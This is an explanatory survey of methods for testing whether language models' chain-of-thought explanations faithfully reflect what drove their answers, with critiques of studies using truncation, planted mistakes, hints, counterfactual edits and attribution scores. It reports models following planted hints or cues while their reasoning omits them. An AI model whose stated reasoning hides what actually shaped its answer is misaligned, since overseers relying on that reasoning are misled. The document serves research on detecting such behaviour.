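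The training allows the model to keep following the professor, as long as it says so in its reasoning. The training also did not carry over to cues that argue against an option. A model trained on professors who favour D became no better at reporting the influence of a professor who says D is wrong, which suggests that it learned to report one kind of influence but learned little about reporting influences in general.

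## Changing the explanation to see whether the answer moves

Editing the question shows what influenced an answer, but not whether the written reasoning had its own influence. To test this, an experimenter keeps the question fixed, alters the reasoning and asks for the answer again. If a model wrote "Jupiter turns once in about ten hours" before choosing B, the experimenter might delete the sentence, or change ten hours to ten days, and see whether the model still picks B. If the answer stays the same, it is insensitive to the explanation, which many researchers have taken as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful.

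### Four ways to tamper with reasoning

The design goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 study by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, done mostly at Anthropic. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from school science to algebra and logic. For each question they collected 100 samples of reasoning, averaging four sentences each. They then asked the model for the single most likely answer and read off the probabilities of the option letters.

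Two of their four interventions test whether the model's answer was already fixed before it finished reasoning. In one, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. In the other, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning from there.

In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, which was option D. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not on the list, and chose C, 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues cite this as a case of the model picking the listed value closest to its result, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. A fixed list of options can therefore hide the effect of a mistake. Had the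 model picked the closest value, it would have answered D again, and the test would have recorded no change even though the mistake had altered the calculation.

The other two interventions test whether the reasoning helps for some reason other than its meaning. When all of it was replaced with rows of dots, the model had as much text to process but no content, and accuracy was no higher than with no reasoning. When another model reworded the opening sentences without seeing the question, accuracy was almost unchanged on nearly every task, so the benefit is unlikely to have come from information hidden in the choice of words.

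### The area over the curve

Truncation produces a curve that plots how often the model already gives its final answer against the share of the reasoning it has seen. Suppose a model gives its final answer in 60% of cases with no reasoning, 80% with a quarter of it, 90% with half, and 100% with three quarters or all of it. The shortfall from 100% is 40, 20, 10, 0 and 0 percentage points. If straight lines connect these values, the average shortfall is 30 percentage points over the first quarter of the reasoning, 15 over the second, 5 over the third and 0 over the last. The mean of these averages is 12.5 percentage points, so the area over the curve is 0.125.

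A score of 0 means that the model always gives its final answer even when shown none of the reasoning. A higher score means that more of the reasoning matters to the answer. In practice the maximum is below 1, because a model that guesses will sometimes match its final answer by chance. With four options and the same five points, a model that guessed at random until the reasoning was complete would score about 0.66.

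Lanham and colleagues calculated the area separately for each length of reasoning and took a weighted average. They did the same for the planted mistakes, using the share of answers that didn't change after a mistake at each position.

| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, truncation | Area, planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
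| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

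The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Reasoning can change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, it often changed the model's choice but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used only the starting point of the curve, which is how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On six tasks it also did so more often than any smaller model. On a separate set of addition problems, the answers with and without reasoning agreed more often for larger models and easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that a model produces faithful reasoning on a task only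 if it is capable enough but not too capable, and that a smaller model may be the better choice where faithfulness matters.

### Accuracy and favourite letters

That would be bad advice if the measure were picking up something other than faithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes with three families of open models and found similar patterns in some of them. The turning point was not always at 13 billion parameters, and in the Pythia family it came at about 1 billion.

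On TruthfulQA, whose published file always lists the right answer as A, the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) scored 100% without reasoning and 98.2% with it. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, it scored 26.0% and 26.6%, about what guessing would achieve, yet its answers with and without reasoning still agreed on 99.2% of the questions. The model nearly always picked the same letter, so this agreement did not come from working out the answer in advance.

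Bentham and colleagues correct for this by dividing the agreement rate by a second rate, the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter without reasoning before and after the options are shuffled:

corrected score = (same answer with and without reasoning) / (same letter after shuffling).

A higher score is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning. A model that always answers A scores 1, because both rates are 100%. A model that always finds the right answer scores 4, because it also agrees with itself 100% of the time, but the right answer keeps its letter in only a quarter of cases when four options are randomly shuffled.

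Accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variance in the agreement rate across models and tasks before the correction, and 74% after it. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure may be little more than a measure of accuracy. They don't accept that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning.

Some of that 74% comes from the correction, since the rate in the denominator falls towards a quarter as a model becomes more accurate. But the objection doesn't depend on the correction, because two right answers to the same question must be the same. On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two answers had to agree in at least 92% of cases, whatever the reasoning contributed. On AQuA, with accuracies of 28% and 43%, they could in principle have differed every time. As a result, the truncation score falls almost steadily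 from top to bottom of the table above, which lists the tasks by accuracy without reasoning.

Bentham and colleagues also showed the options in a different order in each of the two runs. On ARC Easy, this cut the 70-million-parameter model's agreement from 99.4% to 25.0%, but Llama 2 70B's only from 91.1% to 89.2%. Reordering the options removes the effect of a model favouring one letter, but it can't remove the effect of accuracy. The link with accuracy was even stronger in this test, with accuracy accounting for 86% of the variance.

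Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several automatic measures with people's judgements of which reasoning was unfaithful. A baseline that labelled reasoning unfaithful whenever the answer was wrong separated unfaithful from faithful reasoning with an AUROC of 0.696. None of the purpose-built behavioural metrics did better, though a language model prompted to act as a judge reached 0.782. On wrong answers alone, no metric was detectably better than chance.

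In those human labels, 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers, whereas unfaithfulness measured by the agreement rate is highest where models are most often right, so the two are unlikely to measure the same thing. The human labels are also imperfect, because people cannot observe a model's computation and may mark reasoning as unfaithful when it is merely bad.

### What an unmoved answer can mean

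Suppose the experimenter changes "Jupiter turns once in about ten hours" to "ten days" and the model still answers B. The model may have ignored its reasoning, perhaps because a run of B's in the prompt had already led it to choose B. If so, the original explanation was unfaithful.

The model may also have chosen B both times because it learned Jupiter's rotation period in training. In that case, the original sentence was faithful, even though the model did not need to read it. Bentham and colleagues suggest that larger models may store the content of their reasoning in this way, and propose testing this by altering the stored fact inside the model. If the explanation is faithful, altering that fact should affect the answer more than altering a random part of the model.

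A third possibility is that the model corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues let the model continue after the planted sentence, so it could write that Jupiter's day is ten hours long and go on to answer B. A model that does this has taken the planted sentence into account, but the test scores it the same as one that ignored it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that in earlier experiments the conclusion often stayed the same after researchers disrupted the logic leading to it. Reading the continuation can reveal an explicit correction, but if the model corrects the error without mentioning it, the transcript looks the same as if it had ignored the planted sentence.

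Some of the edits meant to plant a mistake may also be harmless. Lanham and colleagues estimate that their method produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have introduced one.

An answer that stays the same when the explanation changes can be misleading, as Zhang and Wu (2026) show in *What Do Rationales Communicate?* by recording a second judgement alongside the answer. They studied systems in which one model call proposes an answer with a rationale and another checks it. The checker receives passages of evidence, the proposed answer and the rationale, and returns a final answer and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the evidence supports the answer. Zhang and Wu kept the evidence and the proposed answer fixed and varied only the rationale, using 400 questions from three datasets that require combining several facts.

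Corrupting the rationale, by swapping a name or date or by making it point to a different answer, changed the support judgement in 34% to 55% of cases but the final answer in only 2% to 30%. When the support judgement changed, the answer stayed the same in 64.7% to 97.1% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of corruption. The highest figure comes from 100 HotpotQA questions, where swapping a name or similar detail changed 34 support judgements, and the answer stayed the same in 33 of those cases.

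The answers alone gave little sign that the checker was reading the rationale. But the checker also wrote short notes, and where corruption changed its judgement, 65% to 79% of the notes mentioned the specific false detail. Harmless rewording changed the support judgement in at most 4% of cases, so sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the result.

The prompt included an instruction to consider whether the rationale was faithful, which made the checker more likely to react to changes in it. Without that instruction, corrupting the rationale still changed 10% to 22% of the support judgements, while harmless rewording changed 0% to 2.5%. The checker was also shown a proposed answer that it could copy, which made its answers less likely to change. When Zhang and Wu removed the proposed answer in a further run on HotpotQA, swapping details in the rationale changed 60% of the support judgements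 but only 13% of the answers.

These were open questions rather than multiple choice, and the checker was reading a rationale from another call, so the result is not direct evidence of whether a model's explanation reports how it chose its own answer. It shows that a model can detect a false statement in a rationale and still keep the answer, because the evidence it was given is enough. A model that knows about Jupiter could similarly keep its answer because its own knowledge is enough.

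### Deleting the evidence that an explanation cites

Corrupting an explanation leaves the facts it relied on in the question. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) removed those facts instead. The study gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 the same 100 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered in up to five steps and had to support every step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The paper describes this as removing reasoning steps, but its sample prompts show that the text was deleted from the question and that the second prompt contained no explanation.

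About one deletion in ten changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues infer that the explanations often failed to reflect what drove the models' choices, but a clue can influence a diagnosis without being necessary for it. One question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, all pointing to a rare inherited disorder. Deleting one clue leaves the others. Here even the deleted clue remained, because the experimenters blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections" but the next sentence still mentioned his repeated hospital admissions for bacterial infections.

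Deletions lowered the accuracy of all three models, although the study also claims that they improved answers more often than they harmed them. That claim compares two rates with very different bases. For ChatGPT-5, deletions corrected 31% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the right ones. But only 8 answers had been wrong and 92 had been right, so deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected, and accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. For Claude, the fall is one percentage point in the paper's text but eight in an appendix table. The rates of spoiled and corrected answers agree with the table.

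In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues placed three solved examples before each question, all with the right answer at B. The pattern had almost no effect. When the right answer to the question was elsewhere, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but there was little influence to mention.

A plain hint had a far larger effect. When a line in the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT-5's accuracy dropped from 91% to 26%. Phrases such as "according to the hint" appeared in 51% of Claude's explanations and in none of ChatGPT-5's or Gemini's. Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not its explanation acknowledged the hint.

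### Arguing for another option

When a model answers before it explains, editing the explanation cannot change the answer, so some researchers put the edited explanation into a new prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) change the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer. In a separate session, they give the model the original question with the edited explanation as context. If the model switches to the answer the edited explanation supports, they count the original explanation as faithful.

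For the planet question, the edited explanation might read, "Venus turns in about ten hours, faster than the others." The original explanation, about Jupiter, passes the test if the model now answers D and fails if it stays with B.

Dhaini and colleagues adapted this test from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, where, as in Kalyvas and colleagues' study, models edited the material they were judging. In one example, Llama 2 70B rejected a job candidate. Asked to edit the résumé so that the answer would be yes, it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science, and in a new session it accepted the edited résumé. The paper counts such an edit as a faithful explanation. The test uses a new session because the request in the old one could have led the model to say yes.

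The paper also asked models to list or black out the words they needed to answer, and checked whether they replied "unknown" once those words were removed. No model or type of explanation consistently did well. In judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, counterfactual edits worked best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B. The paper treats a failure as less informative than a success, because another prompt might have produced an explanation that passed.

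A changed answer means something different when the edit is to the explanation rather than the material. A new degree makes the résumé a different case, so a different decision is evidence of how the model weighs degrees. Adding a false statement about Venus to the explanation leaves the planet question the same, so a switch to D shows that the model is suggestible. The model may have originally picked B because of a run of B's and still switch when given the false statement, in which case an unfaithful explanation passes the test. A faithful explanation can also fail, since a model that picked B based on how fast Jupiter turns may reject the false statement and stay with B.

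This effect could be large, because a single-line MedQA hint that gave no argument moved those models to a wrong option in most cases. If an edited explanation moved them as readily, most of their explanations would pass the test, whatever had produced the original answers.

Dhaini and colleagues also used a second measure of faithfulness, which averages three checks. One again rewrites the explanation to favour another answer. The other two test whether the model can answer questions from its explanation and whether it can detect when important words are missing from the input. They labelled the top quarter of explanations on this measure as faithful and compared these labels with those from the switching test. The two disagreed on about half of the explanations. Some of the disagreement is due to the cut-off at a quarter, since the switching test can pass any number of explanations. But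 two unrelated labels would also disagree on about half if the switching test passed half of the explanations.

Another difficulty is that the study used questions the models had got wrong and had each model write a new explanation for the correct answer. Such an explanation may be useful as an example in a prompt, which was the study's main interest, but it cannot show what produced the model's own choice, because the model had chosen a different answer.

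A control could help separate the two interpretations of a changed answer. The experimenter would give the model an equally fluent argument for D that another model had written from scratch, and compare how often this argument and the altered explanation change the answer. If the other model's argument changed it just as often, the changes would not be evidence of anything specific to the model's own explanation. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison in their prediction study when they exchanged explanations between models.

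## Fixing the answer to see whether the explanation moves

An experimenter can also fix the answer and see whether the explanation changes. The experimenter gives the model the question with one option marked as the answer, asks it to justify that option, and repeats this for every other option. If the justifications are much the same whichever option the model has to defend, none of them gives a reason for choosing one option over another.

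This reproduces answer-then-explain with one difference. The model still draws its explanation from P(*ε* | *x*, *y*), but the experimenter sets *y*.

### Justifying each option in turn

The planet question needs four prompts, one for each planet. The four justifications will always differ a little, if only because they name different planets, so comparing the wording isn't enough. The experimenter therefore hides the names and letters, shows each justification to a reader together with the question, and asks which option it supports. The reader can be a person or another model. The results might look like this:

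| Assigned option | Justification with the name hidden | Option that an informed reader picks |
|---|---|---|
| A, Earth | "It turns once in exactly the 24 hours that make up a day." | A |
| B, Jupiter | "It turns once in about ten hours." | B |
| C, Mars | "It is the smallest of the four, and small planets turn fastest." | C |
| D, Venus | "It spins faster than the others, so its day is the shortest." | B |

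The reader recovers three of the four options, where guessing would recover one on average. The justification for Mars passes even though its claim about small planets is false, because the check measures only whether a text separates the options, not whether it is true. The justification for Venus fails because it only restates the question and gives the reader no way to identify Venus, so the reader answers from prior knowledge and picks Jupiter. To correct for this, the experimenter needs to know what the reader would pick without a justification.

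There is some evidence that the assigned answer changes the content of an explanation in useful ways. Dhaini and colleagues had models justify the right answers to questions the models had got wrong, and also kept the models' explanations of their wrong answers. The justifications of the right answers helped more on average when used as examples in later prompts. But explanations kept part of their benefit even when swapped at random between examples, so some of the help did not depend on the explanation matching the question.

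### Explanations that give the answer away

It is hard to decide how much of the text to hide. If the planet's name stays in, the reader can copy it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this problem, known as label leakage, in much smaller models. An explanation leaks if a reader can predict the answer from the explanation alone. They estimated that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time for commonsense questions with three options, and about 97% of the time for pairs of sentences in which one may imply or contradict the other.

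Leakage is not a fault in itself, since a good explanation usually makes the answer obvious. It becomes a problem when researchers measure an explanation by how well it helps someone predict the model's answer, because "the answer is Jupiter" would then get full marks. Hase and colleagues compared a reader's accuracy with and without the explanation, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two gains:

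LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations give the answer away and raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 95%. The other 20 are misleading and lower it from 70% to 60%. The overall gain is 18 percentage points, but the adjusted score is only (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5, because it gives the two groups equal weight.

The study also used forced justification to build a question-answering system. The system wrote an explanation for each option, conditioned on that option, and a second stage scored each option together with its explanation. On the commonsense questions, the system's explanations scored 10.3, compared with 14.7 for explanations written by people and 3.8 for those from a similar system that wrote its explanations before it had an answer. The reader in these tests was a model. When three of the researchers judged 600 examples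 themselves, their judgments about leakage matched the model's in 468, and most of the disagreements were leaks that the model had missed.

Human explanations can fail too. For a question about when people buy more products, the correct answer was "economic boom", but the human explanation was just "being able to use", one of the other options. Crowd workers' ratings are a poor check for such faults, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

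Hiding the question as well creates the opposite problem. According to Hase and colleagues, Kumar and Talukdar (2020), who also generated an explanation for every possible answer, had people recover the right answer from the explanation alone. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) includes a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. This supports "have fun", but the test can miss that because a reader who can't see the question has to guess what the options are answers to.

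A model trained to recover the right answer from human explanations alone did so for 84.8% of three-option commonsense questions and 68.6% of questions in a five-option version. When it also saw the question, its accuracy rose to 90.4% and 80.8%. For the planet question, it therefore seems best to hide the names and keep the question, while allowing for what the reader already knows.

Wiegreffe and colleagues regard an association between answer and explanation as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They tested for this association by adding random noise to the numerical representation of the question, and found that answers and explanations broke down at about the same level of noise. This is weak evidence that the two have a common source. At the level where both failed on the hamburger question, the model no longer produced a valid answer and its explanation read "a hamburger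 is a hamburger". Noise that severe would probably ruin both outputs even if the model produced them independently.

### Weight of evidence

A reader's choice of option shows which one an explanation favours, but not how strongly. Zhao and Daumé measure that strength in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*. In their opening example, GPT-4 explains why a hotel review is truthful and then why the same review is deceptive, citing the review's positive language both times. They argue that an explanation cannot be faithful if it supports an answer and its negation alike.

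Their measure, PEX (prediction-explanation consistency), uses a statistical quantity called the weight of evidence. For an explanation *e* and an answer *y*, with the question given throughout, it is

log [p(*e* | *y*) / p(*e* | not *y*)] = log [p(*y* | *e*) / p(not *y* | *e*)] − log [p(*y*) / p(not *y*)].

The left side compares how likely the model is to write *e* when its answer is *y* and when it is not. By Bayes' rule, this equals the log odds of *y* after reading *e* minus the log odds before. Suppose a model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.6 before reading the explanation and 0.9 after it. The odds rise sixfold, from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the weight is ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would give −1.79.

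Zhao and Daumé count a score below 0 as inconsistent and, following earlier work, a score above 2 as consistent. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 2 means the odds are multiplied by about 7.4, so even the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 would not count as consistent.

In practice, they calculate the right side of the equation, because the probability of a whole text is hard to estimate and depends on the text's length. The two sides are equal only if all the probabilities come from one coherent distribution, and a language model's probabilities need not be coherent across differently worded prompts. They therefore measure whether the explanation raises the probability the model gives to the answer. This may differ from whether the model would have written a different explanation to defend the opposite answer.

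The experiments used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, half of each set deceptive. Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did little better than guess at first, so Zhao and Daumé trained them on labelled reviews until they scored 93% to 94%, then asked them to explain their answers. The share of inconsistent explanations was 85.6% for Mistral, 75.4% for Llama 2 and 61.7% for Yi-1.5.

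Zhao and Daumé infer that these explanations are also unfaithful, but this doesn't follow. The model's first probability is already based on the review. If the details about the room led the model to classify the review as truthful, they have already raised that probability, and an explanation that cites them may not raise it further. A perfectly faithful explanation could then score 0, and small disturbances could push its score below 0.

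The format of the prompt may also have lowered the scores. The models learned to classify a review directly, but the second probability came from a prompt that added an analysis to the review. Inserting irrelevant text in the same place would show how much the format alone lowers the odds. Zhao and Daumé compared three wordings of the prompt and found that the explanations ranked in moderately to strongly similar orders, but every score could fall below zero without changing the ranking.

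They next trained the models to write more consistent explanations. For each review they sampled 80 explanations, ranked them by PEX, and used pairs from the top and bottom of the ranking to train the model to prefer the better one. The method is called direct preference optimization. Average scores rose for every model:

| Model | Hotel reviews, before | Hotel reviews, after | Product reviews, before | Product reviews, after |
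|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −5.6 | −0.5 | −6.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | −3.9 | 2.7 | −4.4 | −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 1.3 | 5.1 | −1.7 | 0.1 |

Even after training, the typical explanation of a product review by Mistral or Llama 2 made the model less confident of its answer.

To test whether the new explanations were also more faithful, Zhao and Daumé trained a student model on 10 or 20 of the first model's answers and explanations, then had it predict the first model's answers to new reviews, without explanations. Students trained on the more consistent explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher than those trained on the original ones. But the first model was usually right, so anything that helps a student recognise deceptive reviews will also help it match that model's answers. The new explanations may therefore have taught students more about deceptive reviews without describing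 more accurately how the first model classified them.

### From two answers to four

A review is either truthful or deceptive, so evidence for one answer is evidence against the other. But when a question has four options, the same text can have a positive weight for more than one. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.25 for each planet and is given the explanation "It turns in hours, not months." This rules out Venus and leaves Earth, Jupiter and Mars at one third each. The odds of Jupiter rise from 1/3 to 1/2, which gives a weight of 0.41, and Earth and Mars get the same weight. The positive weight for Jupiter would suggest that the explanation is consistent with that answer, although it supports Earth and Mars just as well.

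The trouble lies in "not *y*", which lumps three rivals together. To calculate p(*e* | not B), one has to average the probabilities of the explanation under A, C and D, weighting each by how likely that option was beforehand. An easy distractor can then hide a failure to deal with a hard one. Comparing B with each rival separately avoids this:

log [p(*e* | B) / p(*e* | A)], log [p(*e* | B) / p(*e* | C)], log [p(*e* | B) / p(*e* | D)].

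Only the smallest of these matters. For the sentence about hours and months it is 0, because the text doesn't distinguish Jupiter from Earth or Mars. Zhao and Daumé note that the weight of evidence extends to questions with more than two answers, but they leave those questions to future work.

### Saying why an option is wrong

An explanation that distinguishes B from every other option may have to include reasons the others are wrong. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) tested whether models could give such reasons. They reduced questions from four commonsense and science datasets to two options each, and asked models for either the right option or the wrong one. The two requests are logically equivalent because only one of the two options is right.

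In every dataset, the models were less accurate when asked for the wrong option than when asked for the right one. Smaller models often did worse than guessing. When GPT-3.5 reasoned before answering, asking for the right option and asking for the wrong one led to the same conclusion in 76% to 86% of cases, depending on the dataset. Asking for the right option twice gave the same answer in 95% to 98% of cases, so random variation explains only a small part of the disagreement. Most of the failures that the researchers read contained a reasoning mistake or a rationale that didn't fit the task, such as one arguing that the selected option was correct.

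They suspect that training text contains many explanations of why an answer is right and few of why one is wrong. Some questions also make it hard to explain why an option is wrong without finding the right answer. If the options for 2 + 2 × 2 are 4 and 6, it is hard to explain why 4 is wrong without working out that the answer is 6. The study left out mathematics for this reason, but the planet question has the same problem. A day on Mars lasts about 24 hours, which counts against Mars only in comparison with Jupiter's ten. The sample rationales in the prompts avoided discussing the other option, so a model that followed them closely would have struggled with this question even if it knew all four rotation periods.

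The gap between the two requests was narrower in larger models. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. Balepur and colleagues' 2025 paper on multiple-choice testing reports a related finding by Kawabata and Sugawara (2023): models often explained answers to sub-questions about a passage inaccurately, even when they had answered the main question correctly.

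### Writing bad justifications and recognising them

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write bad justifications on purpose and then to judge them. In one test, the model had to give a wrong answer with confident reasoning and no hint that anything was wrong. In the prompt's example, the question is which planet is closest to the Sun, and the answer given is Venus, because its thick atmosphere traps so much heat that it must orbit nearest. In a second call, the same model was given the question and the text, and had to say whether both the answer and the reasoning were wrong.

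Three related tests asked for other combinations. Mancoridis and Hitzig report agreement between the two calls as (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the second call could only answer yes or no, chance is one half, and the scores convert back to approximate percentages:

| What the first call had to write | Chance-corrected agreement | Approximate raw agreement |
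|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reasons | 0.66 | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reasons | 0.58 | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasons | 0.79 | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasons | −0.08 | 46% |

Results varied widely between models. For right answers with wrong reasons, GPT-4o's two calls always agreed, while GPT-5's agreed no more often than chance. A disagreement doesn't show which call failed, because the first may have written sound reasons by mistake or the second may have missed a flaw. A model that said yes to everything would also score perfectly on all four tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig say they could not fully separate this tendency from real agreement, though the last row shows that the models did not always say yes.

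That last row may partly reflect a fault in the test. Its sample question asks which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and the supposedly incomplete reason is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. According to the paper, further checks, such as division by 5, are necessary. But this reason eliminates the other three options, and it also proves that 11 is prime, because every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. If the models imitated the sample, they may have written complete reasons and then correctly judged them complete.

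Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher agreement between the calls repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' scores on medical exam questions. The relationship comes from differences between ten models, and it disappeared when the researchers looked within each model for the medical concepts on which it was most consistent. Much of the relationship also came from the test of incomplete reasons, which is puzzling because a high score on that test should mean that a model recognises its own omissions. A general tendency to say yes might explain this, but the study cannot show whether it does.

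### A case for every option

A model can know the answer and still argue equally fluently for Earth, Jupiter, Mars and Venus when an experimenter asks it to, just as a debater can argue for an assigned side. The models in Mancoridis and Hitzig's study wrote confident cases for wrong answers and later judged about nine in ten of them to be wrong. Equally fluent arguments are therefore not enough to show that a model doesn't know the answer or is making up its reasons.

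The false statements in such a case are hallucinations in the broad sense, but they say little about what the model would write unprompted. Being told to defend D may also lead a model to write something different from what it would write after choosing D by mistake. (Researchers can avoid the instruction by steering the model's internal activations towards an option.)

Bland justifications are also poor evidence of ignorance. A model that knows Jupiter's rotation period might still write "it spins fastest, so its day is the shortest" for each planet, because a short sentence satisfies the request. A model that wrongly believes Venus turns in eight hours could write four specific and clearly different justifications, pass the check, and still answer D. A model that chose B only because of a run of B's in the prompt could also pass, since the experimenter picks the answers to be justified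 and the check doesn't test how the model chose its own.

Comparing the four justifications is more informative than finding that the model can write them all. A model that knows the rotation periods can support Jupiter with facts but must invent support for Venus, whereas a model that is guessing can support neither better than the other. Some confidence scores use such comparisons. For example, the experimenter could shuffle the justifications and ask the model in a new session which is the soundest. A consistent preference for Jupiter's would suggest that the model was not guessing. But the model with the mistaken belief about Venus would prefer Venus's justification just as consistently, so the comparison can distinguish a belief from a guess but cannot show whether the belief is true.

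## Measuring what drove the answer and comparing it with the explanation

Most of the experiments so far change one piece of text and check how another changes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that such tests measure only whether a model agrees with itself, and cannot by themselves establish faithfulness. The paper calls this agreement self-consistency, a term other researchers use for agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question.

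A test on outputs does not examine the process that led to the answer. Separate parts of a network could produce the answer and the explanation, and the two might still be consistent. A model could also use the same parts for both and produce an explanation that contradicts its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Looking inside the model would not immediately show whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody has determined how much the two processes can differ before it stops being so.

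The argument is a convincing reason not to treat a passed test as proof that an explanation is faithful, but it gives less reason to doubt a failed test. If a line about a professor changes the answer from B to D, the line influenced the answer, whatever happened inside the model, and an explanation that omits the line leaves out a cause.

### Dividing the credit among four words

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the question contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. They claim that it gets closer to the model's workings, but not that it measures faithfulness.

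The contributions are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the tokens of the question and the winnings are the probability of the output. Suppose the question is "Which planet spins fastest?", the answer is "Jupiter", and the experimenter hides different combinations of the last two words. The probability of "Jupiter" is 0.25 with both hidden, 0.35 with only "spins" visible, 0.45 with only "fastest" visible and 0.85 with both visible. Adding "spins" first raises the probability by 0.10, and adding it second raises it by 0.40, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The value for "fastest", calculated the same way, is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.25 to 0.85.

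With all four words in play, the average runs over the 24 orders in which one could add them. CC-SHAP then divides each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, which gives every word a share between −1 and 1. An explanation has many tokens, so the method calculates the shares for each token and averages them. The results might look like this:

| Word in the question | Share in the answer "Jupiter" | Share in "It turns once in ten hours" | Share in "It is the biggest planet" |
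|---|---|---|---|
| Which | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| planet | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| spins | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| fastest | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The score is the cosine similarity between the answer's shares *a* and the explanation's shares *e*:

CC-SHAP = Σ *aⱼeⱼ* / (√Σ *aⱼ*² × √Σ *eⱼ*²).

The score is 0.93 for the explanation about ten hours and 0.06 for the one about size. It should also be low when the prompt contains a run of solved examples with the answer B, because the model's answer would depend mostly on those examples, while the sentence about Jupiter would depend mainly on the words "shortest day".

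But the measure does not account for what an explanation asserts. The explanation "It turns once in ten months" would probably draw on the same words as "It turns once in ten hours" and score about as well.

The calculation is also slow. A 40-token question has more than a trillion possible combinations of hidden and visible tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank sample twice as many combinations as there are tokens, plus one, which would be 81 here, and still need about four minutes per example.

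### Eleven models and conflicting verdicts

To compare their measure with earlier tests, Parcalabescu and Frank ran them all on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. The models came from the Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2 families. These are some of the results for pairs of sentences in which one may imply or contradict the other:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, chat version | GPT-2 |
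|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Reasoning mentions a cue that changed the answer | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Answer changes when the reasoning is cut short | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Answer changes after a planted mistake | 58% | 18% | 0% |
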